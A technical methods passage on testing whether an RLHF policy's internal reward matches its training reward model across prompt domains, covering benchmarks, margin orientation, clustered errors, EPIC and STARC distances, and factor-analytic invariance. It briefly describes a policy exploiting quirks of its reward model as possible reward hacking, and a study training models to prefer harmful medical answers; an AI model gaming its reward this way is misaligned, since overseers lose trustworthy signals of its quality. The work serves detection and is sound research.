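The simplest way to choose domains is to sort prompts by topic. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, used automatic classifiers and manual inspection to sort prompts into domains such as mathematics and factual questions. Topics are easy to label, but one topic can call for opposite behaviours. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, which has a safety section of 740 prompts. A model should refuse 490 of them and answer the other 250, which only sound dangerous, like a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

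Sorting prompts by the behaviour wanted can be better than sorting them by topic. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training data so that it would rely less on length and formatting. They then tested it on pairs in which the better response was also the longer or more heavily formatted one. Accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points on safety prompts that a model should answer, but by only 6.3 points on those it should refuse. Averaging over a single safety domain would have hidden this difference.

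Domains can also follow user groups or languages. Different groups tend to ask different questions, so *Toward Large Language Models that Benefit for All* drops the usual requirement that all groups have the same prompts. Every reward model it evaluates shows significant differences between groups, but these differences may come from the topics of the prompts. Researchers comparing languages can avoid this problem by translating the same prompts into each one.

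A fourth rule uses each prompt type's share of the training data. This is the most direct way to check whether the policy diverges where it had little training, but it requires access to the data. The reward model's training data matters too. Malik and colleagues found that one preference dataset helped reward models most on safety and on staying on topic, while another was better for factual accuracy.

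A domain is a set of prompts. Qualities of responses, such as harmlessness, are criteria on which a scorer might judge responses in any domain, so they are not domains themselves. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on six such qualities, including correctness and verbosity.

A researcher who borrows a dataset's domain labels needs to check them against how the dataset was built. The safety domain of *RMGAP* (2026), another reward model benchmark, excludes every item in which any response contains a standard refusal, so it can't be used to study those refusals.

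### Few broad domains or many narrow ones

The safety example supports using narrow domains, since a broad one can hide opposite effects. But narrow domains require many more prompts in total. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* suggests at least 200 respondents per group for tests based on logistic regression. If each respondent corresponds to one independent prompt, four domains need 800 prompts and forty need 8,000. Without a correction for the number of tests, forty tests at the 5% level would also produce two false alarms on average if nothing were wrong.

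Partial pooling makes the estimates for small domains more stable. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of recent methods, explains it for groups that combine two characteristics. Suppose coding prompts shift the internal margin by 0.2 and Spanish prompts shift it by 0.1. We would then expect Spanish coding prompts to shift it by 0.3, and only a departure from 0.3 is specific to the combination. Partial pooling pulls the estimate for Spanish coding prompts towards 0.3, and pulls harder when there are fewer of them. But it also shrinks the estimate of a real divergence that exists only in one small domain.

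For a first study, a handful of broad domains seems best, divided wherever the desired behaviour changes. The researcher can also record narrower labels and use them later to examine a domain that the main test flags.

### Where the responses come from

Responses can come from the reference model, from the trained policy, or from an editor who changes an existing response. Most benchmarks use a fixed set unrelated to the policy under study, which can mislead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study attempts to remove a bias, such as a preference for length, from a reward model. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model. Any score computed on a fixed audit set is the same in all four, even if the auditor knows the true reward. After training, the correction succeeds cleanly in one case. In the others, the policy replaces the old bias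 with a different one, gets worse, or improves but also picks up a new bias. They recommend testing on responses that the optimised policy writes.

Experiments by Malik and colleagues support the same conclusion. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with how well each model could pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Policies often improved little when their reward model was built on a different base model from their own, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark.

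The trained policy's responses tend to resemble each other, so if every response comes from the policy, the margins are small and noise hides much of the relationship. Responses from the reference model add variety, but in a mixed pair the log-ratio will tend to be higher for the policy's response, whichever response the reward model scores higher. This is because the average log-ratio reward over the policy's own samples is β times the KL divergence, which cannot be negative, while the average over the reference model's samples cannot be positive. If one domain has more mixed pairs than another, this tendency could look like a difference in reward.

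Editing responses gives the most control over the pairs. RM-Bench, the benchmark that Wang, Donoway and Murfet used, starts with detailed responses in Markdown and adds two versions of each, which a language model rewrote as detailed plain text and as a short answer. Three versions of the better response and three of the worse one make nine pairs. The reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet started from chose correctly 87.6% of the time when the better response had the richer style, and 42.4% when the worse one did. In chat the two figures were 90.5% and 29.9%, but on requests that should be refused they were 99.1% and 96.9%. The prompts were the same in each comparison, so the choice of pairs alone can make a reward model look excellent or worse than chance. The size of this effect depends on the domain.

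An edited response may be one that neither model would have written, and a single odd phrase in it can then dominate the log-ratio. A sensible design uses all three sources in the same proportions in every domain, records the source of each response, and repeats the analysis without the edited responses.

Researchers should choose the pairs without looking at how much the scorers disagree. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) instead picks the pairs on which two reward models differ most. This is an efficient way to decide which model is better, because human judges need to label only a few pairs. But it would exaggerate the disagreement in any domain, since the largest differences are partly due to noise.

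### Overlap in training margin

A test that compares domains at equal training margins needs domains whose training margins overlap. Suppose the reward model prefers refusals by 4 to 8 points on requests that should be refused, while chat margins run from −1.5 to 1.5. No refusal pair then has a matching chat pair. Statistical software will still produce an answer by extending the line for chat beyond the chat pairs' range. If internal margins level off once training margins exceed 3 points in every domain, the refusal domain will appear to have a different scale, even though the two rewards are related in the same way in every domain.

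Partial overlap also makes DIF harder to detect. Allahyari, Jafari and Bagheri (2016), in *A Simulation Study to Assess the Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, simulated a ten-item questionnaire with DIF of a known size. When the two groups' distributions were strongly skewed in opposite directions, the test detected the DIF less than 36% of the time.

The researcher can check early whether the domains' training margins overlap by running a pilot with about 30 prompts per domain. Scoring the pilot only with the reward model avoids revealing any results. If the distributions don't overlap, the researcher can add closer pairs to the refusal domain, such as two refusals of different quality, or more unequal pairs to chat. In a DIF analysis, the researcher can also validly drop pairs outside the shared range, because the training margin is the matching variable. In a factor analysis,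 the training margin is one of the indicators, so selecting pairs by it can distort the loadings. Selecting by internal margin would bias both analyses.

### Orientation

Margins remove the constant that neither reward identifies for a prompt, but they require choosing which response to subtract from the other. This choice affects whether a constant shift is visible, but not whether the two scorers agree on a pair, because swapping the responses changes the sign of both margins.

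As an example, the table uses four pairs of medical answers with the shift described earlier, which adds half a point to the more cautious response's score. The middle columns subtract the bolder response's score from the more cautious one's. The last two columns show the same pairs in an order that a coin toss might give, with the responses in pairs 1 and 4 swapped.

| Pair | Training margin, cautious minus bolder | Internal margin, cautious minus bolder | Training margin, random order | Internal margin, random order |
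|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With the consistent orientation, a line with slope 1 and intercept 0.5 passes through all four points, so the shift appears as the intercept. With the random order, the best line has slope 1 and intercept 0, and every point lies 0.5 above or below it, so the shift appears as noise. Other random orders give other intercepts, but reversing all four pairs reverses the sign of the intercept, so the expected intercept is zero however large the shift is.

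Psychologists who study couples and siblings often face this problem. Kenny (2015), in *Dyadic Analysis*, advises fitting no intercept when the order within pairs is arbitrary, because the result would otherwise depend on that order. When a real attribute distinguishes the two members, as with a boss and an employee, the average difference between them is meaningful and can be tested.

The attribute can also go into the regression directly:

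internal margin = b × training margin + c × s + noise

Here s is +1 if the first response is more cautious and −1 if the second is, and there is no intercept. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of all three variables, which leaves b and c unchanged. In the example, c is 0.5 for both orders. This version can include several attributes at once, with s set to zero when two responses do not differ on an attribute.

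A useful attribute varies within pairs in every domain, and people or software can determine it without seeing either score. Length meets both conditions, so "longer minus shorter" is a natural default. "Refusing minus complying" works only where some responses refuse. Length and refusal can also be hard to separate because, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet point out, a full answer is likely to be much longer than a refusal. In pairs with one of each, "longer minus shorter" nearly always means "complying minus refusing", so a shift could reflect either preference. The study needs some long refusals to tell them apart.

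Always putting the response with the higher training reward first makes all the training margins positive, which weakens correlations. In *Calculating Within-Pair Difference Scores in the Co-twin Control Design*, Madrid-Valero, Verhulst and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 twin pairs with two related traits. The differences in the two traits correlated at 0.60 when the order of the twins was random, but at 0.41 when the twin with more of the first trait always came first. The relationship between the traits was the same in both cases, but the second ordering removed half the range of differences. Ordering by training reward would also leave the intercept with no useful interpretation, because it would not correspond to any attribute of the responses.

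### Pairs that share a prompt

Responses are easy to generate, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of responses. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used four to nine responses per prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, so a batch of 64 prompts could contain 2,304 comparisons. But comparisons that share a prompt are highly correlated, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, and a reward model overfits if training treats them as separate examples. Some score margins are also completely redundant. Five responses make ten pairs but have only five scores, so four well-chosen margins determine the other six.

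Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, for which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives Kish's formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar pairs from the same prompt are. In a regression, the relevant correlation is mainly between the pairs' errors around the line. With 10 pairs per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7. A thousand pairs from 100 prompts then carry about as much information about an average as 270 independent pairs. Standard errors calculated without accounting for the design effect will be about half as large as they should be.

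Adding pairs to the same prompts hardly helps. Twenty pairs for each of the 100 prompts would be worth about 299 independent pairs, and adding more could never raise the total above 333. Doubling the number of prompts instead would bring the total to 541. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly found that, for reward model test sets with a fixed annotation budget, the benefit of more responses per prompt faded quickly.

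Errors of this size occur in real evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) studied DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. He calculated a standard error of 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for shared passages. He recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Here, that would mean reporting the number of prompts next to the number of pairs.

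The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original domain, keeps all of each prompt's pairs, and repeats the analysis. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions and their paraphrases. If a study uses translations of one prompt in several language domains, all of them should enter or leave the sample together.

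Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of prompts. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for standard errors that allow for clustering, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### A study of four domains

The following design puts these choices together, and later examples use it. The shares of the RLHF training prompts are invented.

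| Domain | Prompts | Share of RLHF prompts | What makes a response more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Everyday questions, advice and writing | 60% | It admits doubts and limits |
| Coding | Requests to write, fix or explain a program | 25% | It checks inputs and warns before deleting data |
| Medical advice | Health questions that a model should answer | 5% | It explains risks and suggests seeing a doctor |
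| Requests to be refused | Requests for help with serious harm | 10% | It refuses |

Each domain has 300 single-turn prompts in English, none from the training data of the policy or the reward model. A prompt that fits two domains goes to the one listed lower in the table, so a request for malware counts as a request the policy should refuse. Two people label every prompt independently, and the study excludes those they disagree on.

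Every prompt has five responses: two from the trained policy, two from the reference model, and one edited. To produce the edited response, an editor makes the bolder of the reference model's two responses more cautious without changing its length by more than 10%. In the refusal domain, this usually turns a complying answer into a refusal. The five responses make ten pairs, four of which include the edited response. That gives 3,000 pairs per domain, equivalent to about 810 independent pairs if the intraclass correlation is 0.3.

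For each pair, the study records the training margin and three internal margins, which come from the log-ratio, a probe trained on external labels, and the policy's own judgements. In the main analysis, each margin is the longer response's score minus the shorter one's. In a second analysis, it is the more cautious response's score minus the bolder one's, and people who see none of the scores label which response is more cautious. All confidence intervals come from resampling prompts within each domain.

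## Simple comparisons by domain and what they have found

Some differences between domains are visible in a scatter plot, so it makes sense to plot the data before fitting any latent-variable model. For each domain and readout, the researcher plots every pair as a point, with the training margin on the horizontal axis and the internal margin on the vertical axis. The four-domain study has three readouts, so it needs twelve plots.

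Points in the upper right and lower left of the plot are pairs on which both scorers prefer the same response. If margins are calculated as longer minus shorter, a line that crosses the vertical axis above zero means that the internal reward favours length more than the training reward does. A curve that flattens at both ends means that internal margins level off as the training reward's margins grow in either direction. Two separate clouds suggest that the domain mixes two kinds of pair, such as pairs with one refusal and pairs with none.

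### Slope, agreement and correlation

Three numbers summarise each plot. The regression slope gives the change in internal margin that goes with one point of training margin. The share of pairs ranked alike is the easiest to explain, and it does not depend on the units of either reward. The correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, but it also depends on how widely the training margins vary:

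correlation = bσ / √(b²σ² + s²)

Here b is the slope, σ is the standard deviation of the training margins, and s is the standard deviation of the points around the line. Suppose b and s are both 1 in chat and in medical advice, so the two rewards are related in the same way. If σ is 2 in chat, the correlation there is 0.89. If σ is 0.5 in medical advice, the correlation there is 0.45. Psychometricians call this effect range restriction.

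Range restriction also lowers the share of pairs that the two scorers rank the same way. If the margins follow a normal distribution around zero, the scorers agree on 85% of chat pairs but only 65% of medical pairs, because the medical domain has more near-ties. At a training margin of 0.5, they agree 69% of the time in both domains, and at a margin of 2, 98% of the time.

The slope does not have this problem, so it is better to compare slopes and residual spreads first. A researcher who wants comparable correlations can estimate what a domain's correlation r would be if its training margins varied u times as widely:

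adjusted correlation = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.45 and u = 4, this gives 0.89, the same as in chat. The adjustment assumes that the slope and residual spread would stay the same over the wider range. It can show that a low correlation is consistent with range restriction, but it cannot rule out other problems.

### Correcting for unreliability

A noisy readout also lowers the correlation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that would reappear if we measured again. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.72 in chat and 0.54 in medical advice. The training margin has a reliability of 0.9 in both domains, while the internal margin has a reliability of 0.9 in chat and 0.5 in medical advice. The corrected correlation is then about 0.80 in both domains.

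- Chat: 0.72 / √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.80
- Medical advice: 0.54 / √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.80

The whole difference came from the readout. It is therefore important to estimate reliability separately in each domain.

To repeat the measurement, the researcher can reword the question that elicits the policy's own judgements, or train a second probe on other data. A log-ratio and a reward model return the same number every time for the same input, so the researcher has to change the input, for example by paraphrasing both responses, scoring them again, and correlating the new margins with the old ones. This treats any sensitivity to wording as noise, which is reasonable for correctness but not for politeness.

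Noise in the training margin also flattens the slope. If the reward model's quirks add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each training margin, a true slope of 1 appears as 0.94 when the underlying margins have a standard deviation of 2, and as 0.5 when they have a standard deviation of 0.5. The quirks count as noise here, even though they are part of the training reward, because the policy never received scores for the test prompts and so could not have learned quirks specific to them.

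Corrected correlations are less stable than raw ones and can exceed 1 in small samples. Researchers should re-estimate the reliabilities each time they resample the prompts, so that the confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates.

### Distances between reward functions

Another way to get one number per domain is to calculate a distance between the two reward functions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed one such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They developed it for tasks such as simulated robot control, where an agent moves between states and receives a reward at each step.

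In such tasks, reward functions with very different values can make the same behaviour optimal. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a long episode, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state.

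EPIC removes the shaping by calculating a canonical reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here a is the action, and E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The next step is to calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores positive rescaling and added constants, so this step removes the remaining irrelevant differences:

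EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The formula becomes simpler if we treat the prompt as the starting state and the whole response as a single action that ends the episode. No reward follows the response, so the term for later rewards disappears, and the last term is the same for every response. This leaves the response's reward minus the average reward of responses to the same prompt. In the four-domain study, the researcher would subtract each prompt's average from its five scores separately for each scorer, pool the 1,500 centred scores in a domain, and convert the correlation between scorers to a distance. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports one EPIC distance for each environment, comparing vision-language reward models with the true reward.

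Centring matters because raw scores can correlate for the wrong reasons. Gleave and colleagues show that when episodes start from different states, reward shaping can push the correlation of total rewards to almost any value. In one simple task, a distance based on raw totals was 0.56 for two equivalent rewards, while the EPIC distance was below 0.001. In RLHF, the prompts are the starting states, and the log-ratio reward contains an unknown constant for each prompt, which centring within prompts removes.

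EPIC removes constants added to all responses to a prompt, but not a preference for one kind of response. In the four medical pairs discussed earlier, the internal reward added half a point to the more cautious response. Centring by prompt does not cancel that half point, so the EPIC distance is 0.29.

The distance also depends on which responses the researcher samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It was identical to the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal. When they sampled states with a randomly moving agent, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, about half that of the best learned reward. With a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the maze, against −5.5 for one trained on the best learned reward. For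 language models, mixing responses from the policy, the reference model and an editor reduces the risk of missing such a difference.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating EPIC exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Five responses per prompt give an approximation, but they should be responses to that prompt, because a reward model may score mismatched text unpredictably. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) likewise notes that EPIC's random draws can fall outside a learned reward's training distribution.

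### STARC and its guarantees

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a successor with stronger guarantees. Their concern is regret, the reward lost under one function by following a policy that the other prefers. They measure it as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible policies, and show that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee small regret in this sense. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is

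d(R₁, R₂) = m( c(R₁) / n(c(R₁)), c(R₂) / n(c(R₂)) )

The function c removes potential shaping and any differences that average out over random next states. Dividing by n, a measure of the reward's size, removes its scale, and m measures the distance between the two resulting rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, and is zero only if both rewards rank all policies the same way.

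In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Some of this advantage may not carry over to text, where the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token, so there are no random next states to average over. For whole responses, STARC is exactly twice the EPIC distance if both are centred by the same prompt averages and STARC uses Euclidean length for both its normalising function n and its distance m. The two would then rank domains in the same order. STARC's guarantees also concern all possible policies, and five responses per prompt cannot establish them.

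Noise raises these distances. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero. They think this happened because the estimate sums absolute values, so errors cannot cancel. A useful baseline for each domain is the distance between a readout on the original responses and the same readout on paraphrases of them.

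Even a precise EPIC distance does not identify how the two rewards differ. EPIC ignores scale, so if internal margins equal training margins in coding and are exactly half as large in medical advice, the distance is zero within each domain. If both domains have the same number of pairs and the same spread of training margins, the pooled distance is 0.16. A researcher who reports only distances by domain would miss this scale difference, which affects how far training moves the policy.

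### Where log-ratio rewards and reward models differ

Most published comparisons measure how often each scorer picks the response that annotators preferred. This is only indirect evidence of how often the scorers agree with each other. Two scorers that each match the annotators 70% of the time could agree on every pair or disagree on as many as 60% of pairs.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of log-ratio rewards, trained with DPO, and explicit reward models, which have their own scoring layer. Both were trained on the same preference data. On new pairs from that dataset, the two were about equally good, with the explicit models winning 52% of the comparisons. Across five settings with shifted prompts or responses, the log-ratio rewards were less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7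 at most.

The results by category are less consistent. The table shows the log-ratio's accuracy on RewardBench minus the explicit model's, in percentage points, for a model with 2 billion parameters. Humans made the choices in Arena and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 made those in UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | +6.2 | +1.6 | −4.4 | +11.6 |
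| HH-RLHF | −23.7 | +7.3 | −5.8 | −5.4 |
| UltraFeedback | −2.0 | −7.5 | −1.9 | −11.2 |

On reasoning, the log-ratio was well ahead after training on Arena but well behind after training on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues say reasoning needs further investigation because their training experiments did not focus on it. Safety was the only category in which the log-ratio was behind after all three kinds of training.

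*RMGAP*, a more recent paper, tests whether scorers can identify which style of response a prompt requires. It compares a reward model and a DPO policy built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward model was more accurate in all four domains, by 8.9 points in safety, 8.7 in chat, 6.4 in writing and 5.2 in reasoning.

### Why the log-ratio depends on wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, investigates the cause of the accuracy gap. Razin and colleagues prove that a log-ratio reward can separate correct from incorrect answers while the probability of writing a correct one rises by no more than a constant factor, and so remains tiny if it started tiny. This contradicts a popular explanation for the gap, that a log-ratio reward must learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognising them. They also trained models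 to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The log-ratio classified 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the policy wrote no correct routes.

Their own explanation concerns how one training step affects other responses. Let h be the vector that the network computes for a prompt and response together. If h itself stays fixed during training, a step on one preference pair changes an explicit model's reward for another response in proportion to

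h(other) · [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ]

When training raises the reward of a chosen response, the reward of a paraphrase usually rises too, because the two have similar vectors. The log-ratio depends on the probabilities of individual tokens. In the formula for how it changes, matching tokens have positive weights, but different tokens can have negative weights, especially if they would fit in the same place. For example, raising the probability of "yes" can lower the probability of "certainly". In a simplified case with fixed vectors and one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that the log-ratio's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50%, however long training lasts.

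They also trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement (for example, "In my view, the answer is yes") over responses that disagreed. Both types of model learned this perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models were still always right, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training must have pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

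On realistic data, the effect was smaller and depended on the kind of change. Razin and colleagues trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and averaged the results:

| Test data | Explicit model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

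The log-ratio's advantage in the last row came from code and one of the two mathematics datasets, and the methods tied on the other mathematics dataset. After training on mathematics instead, the explicit models scored 98.8% on a second mathematics dataset and the log-ratio scored 51.5%, so the topic alone doesn't explain the gap.

These log-ratios came from training directly on preference pairs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is scored on many phrasings that it writes itself, which may make it less sensitive to wording. But it still learns through token probabilities, so a domain with unusual phrasing could appear to diverge because of the log-ratio readout. If paraphrasing the responses changes the log-ratio margins much more than the probe's margins, the log-ratio is a more likely cause of the divergence than the policy.

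### A change of scale that also reversed some pairs

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give a clear example of scale and ranking changing together. They further trained an open reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers to prefer the politer answer in each pair. They then tested both versions of the model on 799 pairs of responses, one harmful and one sound, covering eight kinds of advice. The original model preferred the sound response in every pair, by an average of 37.1 points. After the training, the average margin fell to 3.0 points, and the model preferred the sound response in 90.5% of pairs.

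The change of scale differed by domain. Average margins shrank about tenfold for relationship advice and eighteenfold for medical advice. The model preferred the harmful response in 2% of relationship pairs and 22% of medical ones.

Dividing all the margins by a positive number cannot reverse any pair, so something else must also have changed. The margins' standard deviation shrank only about sixfold while their average shrank twelvefold, which would fit a shift towards the harmful responses as well as a smaller scale. Puri and Prakash suggest this may be because the politer training answers were often less specific, and the harmful test answers were the more reassuring ones.

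They also trained reward models and language models on the same 1,000 medical pairs with the harmful answer marked as preferred. The Llama reward model then preferred the harmful response in 87.6% of test pairs, compared with 66.8% for the DPO-trained language model. For Qwen, the figures were 91.5% and 30.0%. They measured the language models' preferences by average log-probability per token, without subtracting the reference model's. The language models already favoured the sound response in more than three quarters of pairs before training, so this measure may miss much of what training changed and overstate the divergence.

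### Different causes with the same numbers

The next table shows why these checks cannot identify what has changed. Margins are again calculated as longer minus shorter, and training margins average zero. In the baseline, training margins have a standard deviation of 2, the slope is 1 and the residual standard deviation is 1. Every other row changes one thing from the baseline.

| What changes | Slope | Correlation | Ranked alike | EPIC distance |
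|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.0 | 0.89 | 85% | 0.23 |
| Training margins vary a quarter as much | 1.0 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.53 |
| Internal margins are half as large | 0.5 | 0.89 | 85% | 0.23 |
| The readout is noisier | 1.0 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.53 |
| The internal reward adds 2 points to the longer response | 1.0 | 0.89 | 68% | 0.41 |
| The internal reward mostly follows another quality | 0.5 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.53 |

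Three rows have the same correlation, agreement and distance, yet only the last row involves a different construct. The slope can help tell the rows apart, but not reliably, because a different construct could produce almost any slope. A narrow range is easy to check for using the training margins alone. A noisy readout is harder to distinguish from an internal reward that follows another quality, since both scatter the points around the line. With several readouts, the researcher can check whether the same pairs lie far from the line in each one, as they would if the internal reward followed another quality. Independent noise would affect different pairs in each readout.

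## Testing one shared construct with multi-group factor analysis

Factor analysis formally compares several readouts by estimating what their scores have in common and separating that from each score's errors. The multi-group version fits the same equations in every domain at once, so a researcher can find out which parts of the equations differ between domains.

### The equations and the number of scores they need

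The equation for one indicator in one domain has the same form as the one for examiners' marks:

margin = α + λξ + ε

The margin comes from one reward model or one readout. The factor ξ is the unobserved margin that the indicators share, and every indicator has its own intercept α, loading λ and residual ε. Let κ and φ be the factor's mean and variance in a domain, and let θ be the variance of an indicator's residual. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, works from the same equation, which implies the following for indicators j and k:

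- Mean of indicator j: α_j + λ_j κ
- Variance of indicator j: λ_j² φ + θ_j
- Covariance of indicators j and k: λ_j λ_k φ

The basic model assumes that different indicators have independent residuals, so θ does not appear in their covariance. Software searches for the parameter values that most closely reproduce the observed means, variances and covariances.

Whether those values are unique depends on how many indicators there are. A factor has no natural unit, so researchers usually fix its variance at 1. Each indicator then brings two unknowns, a loading and a residual variance. (Each also brings one mean and one intercept, which cancel out in the count.)

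| Indicators of one factor | Observed variances and covariances | Unknowns | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

A training margin and a single readout are not enough to determine the factor loadings, because infinitely many pairs of loadings fit the correlation between two indicators. For example, a correlation of 0.6 could come from loadings of 0.6 and 1, or from two loadings of about 0.77.

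A one-factor model with three indicators has exactly one solution, which reproduces the data perfectly, so its fit is not evidence for a single factor, but the solution can still be impossible. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares three scores for how responsive language models are. The models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from LLM judges and at 0.18 with ratings from humans, while judges and humans correlated at 0.59. One factor could produce these correlations only if the judges' loading were √(0.53 × 0.59 / 0.18) = 1.32, and a standardised loading cannot exceed 1. With only 25 models, chance could explain the impossible loading, and a bootstrap test did not rule out a single factor.

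Four indicators leave two degrees of freedom, so a one-factor model can fail to fit. The four-domain study already records four margins for each pair, one from the reward model and three from the policy. But if the reward model's margin had a low loading, the researcher still could not tell whether it was noisy or measured something else. Three indicators for each reward would be better.

### Three indicators for each reward

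The log-ratio, the probe and the policy's own judgements can serve as indicators of the internal reward. The indicators of the training reward can be the original reward model and two more trained on the same preference data with different random seeds. The factor shared by these three models captures what the data and training method reliably produce, including biases such as a preference for longer responses. Anything specific to the original reward model goes into its residual.

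The policy trained against the original reward model and could have learned to exploit one of its quirks. The policy's internal margins would then correlate more strongly with the original than with the copies, and the factor model would fit badly. A researcher who finds this pattern should investigate it as possible reward hacking.

Some reward models score criteria such as correctness and clarity separately, which provides several indicators without retraining. However, correctness may deserve more weight in coding than in chat, so the loadings of these scores could legitimately differ between domains. This makes them harder to interpret than scores from retrained copies of the reward model.

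Six indicators have 21 variances and covariances. A model with one factor for each reward has 13 unknowns: six loadings, six residual variances and the correlation between the factors. That leaves eight degrees of freedom in each domain, or 32 in a study of four domains.

### Four levels of invariance

The table shows which constraints researchers add at each step, for four domains with six indicators.

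| Level | Equal in every domain | Degrees of freedom | What the researcher can compare between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators belong to which factor | 32 | Factor correlations |
| Metric | Loadings as well | 44 | Slopes between the factors |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | 56 | Average factor margins, and so constant shifts |
| Strict | Residual variances as well | 74 | Raw margins, with some limits |

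Holding the loadings equal across domains removes 18 unknowns, because three domains no longer have their own six loadings. But the shared loadings now set the scale of the factors in those domains, so the model can estimate six factor variances that were previously fixed at 1. The net gain is 12 degrees of freedom. Holding the intercepts equal also removes 18 unknowns and lets the model estimate six factor means, for another net gain of 12.

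**Configural invariance** fails when the indicators group differently in some domain. On requests that should be refused, for example, the policy's judgements might correlate more with the reward models than with the log-ratio and the probe. The three readouts would then not share a single internal reward. Sühr and colleagues note that failed invariance can mean either a flawed instrument or a different construct, so the researcher should first check whether the judgements are accurate on those requests.

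**Metric invariance** can fail even when the items group as expected. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had language models answer personality questionnaires as particular people, then compared the structure of the models' answers with the structure of those people's own answers. One model reproduced the expected five groups of items regardless of how much information it had about each person. Yet no comparison between people and their simulated twins reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings.

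If only the log-ratio's loading halves in medical advice, the likely cause is the readout, perhaps because the policy had little training there. If the probe's loading falls while the judgements' loading rises, the internal factor is a different mixture. But if all three loadings halve together, this is equivalent to a factor with a quarter of the variance, and metric invariance holds. So we have to look at the slope between the factors to find a change in the scale of the whole internal reward.

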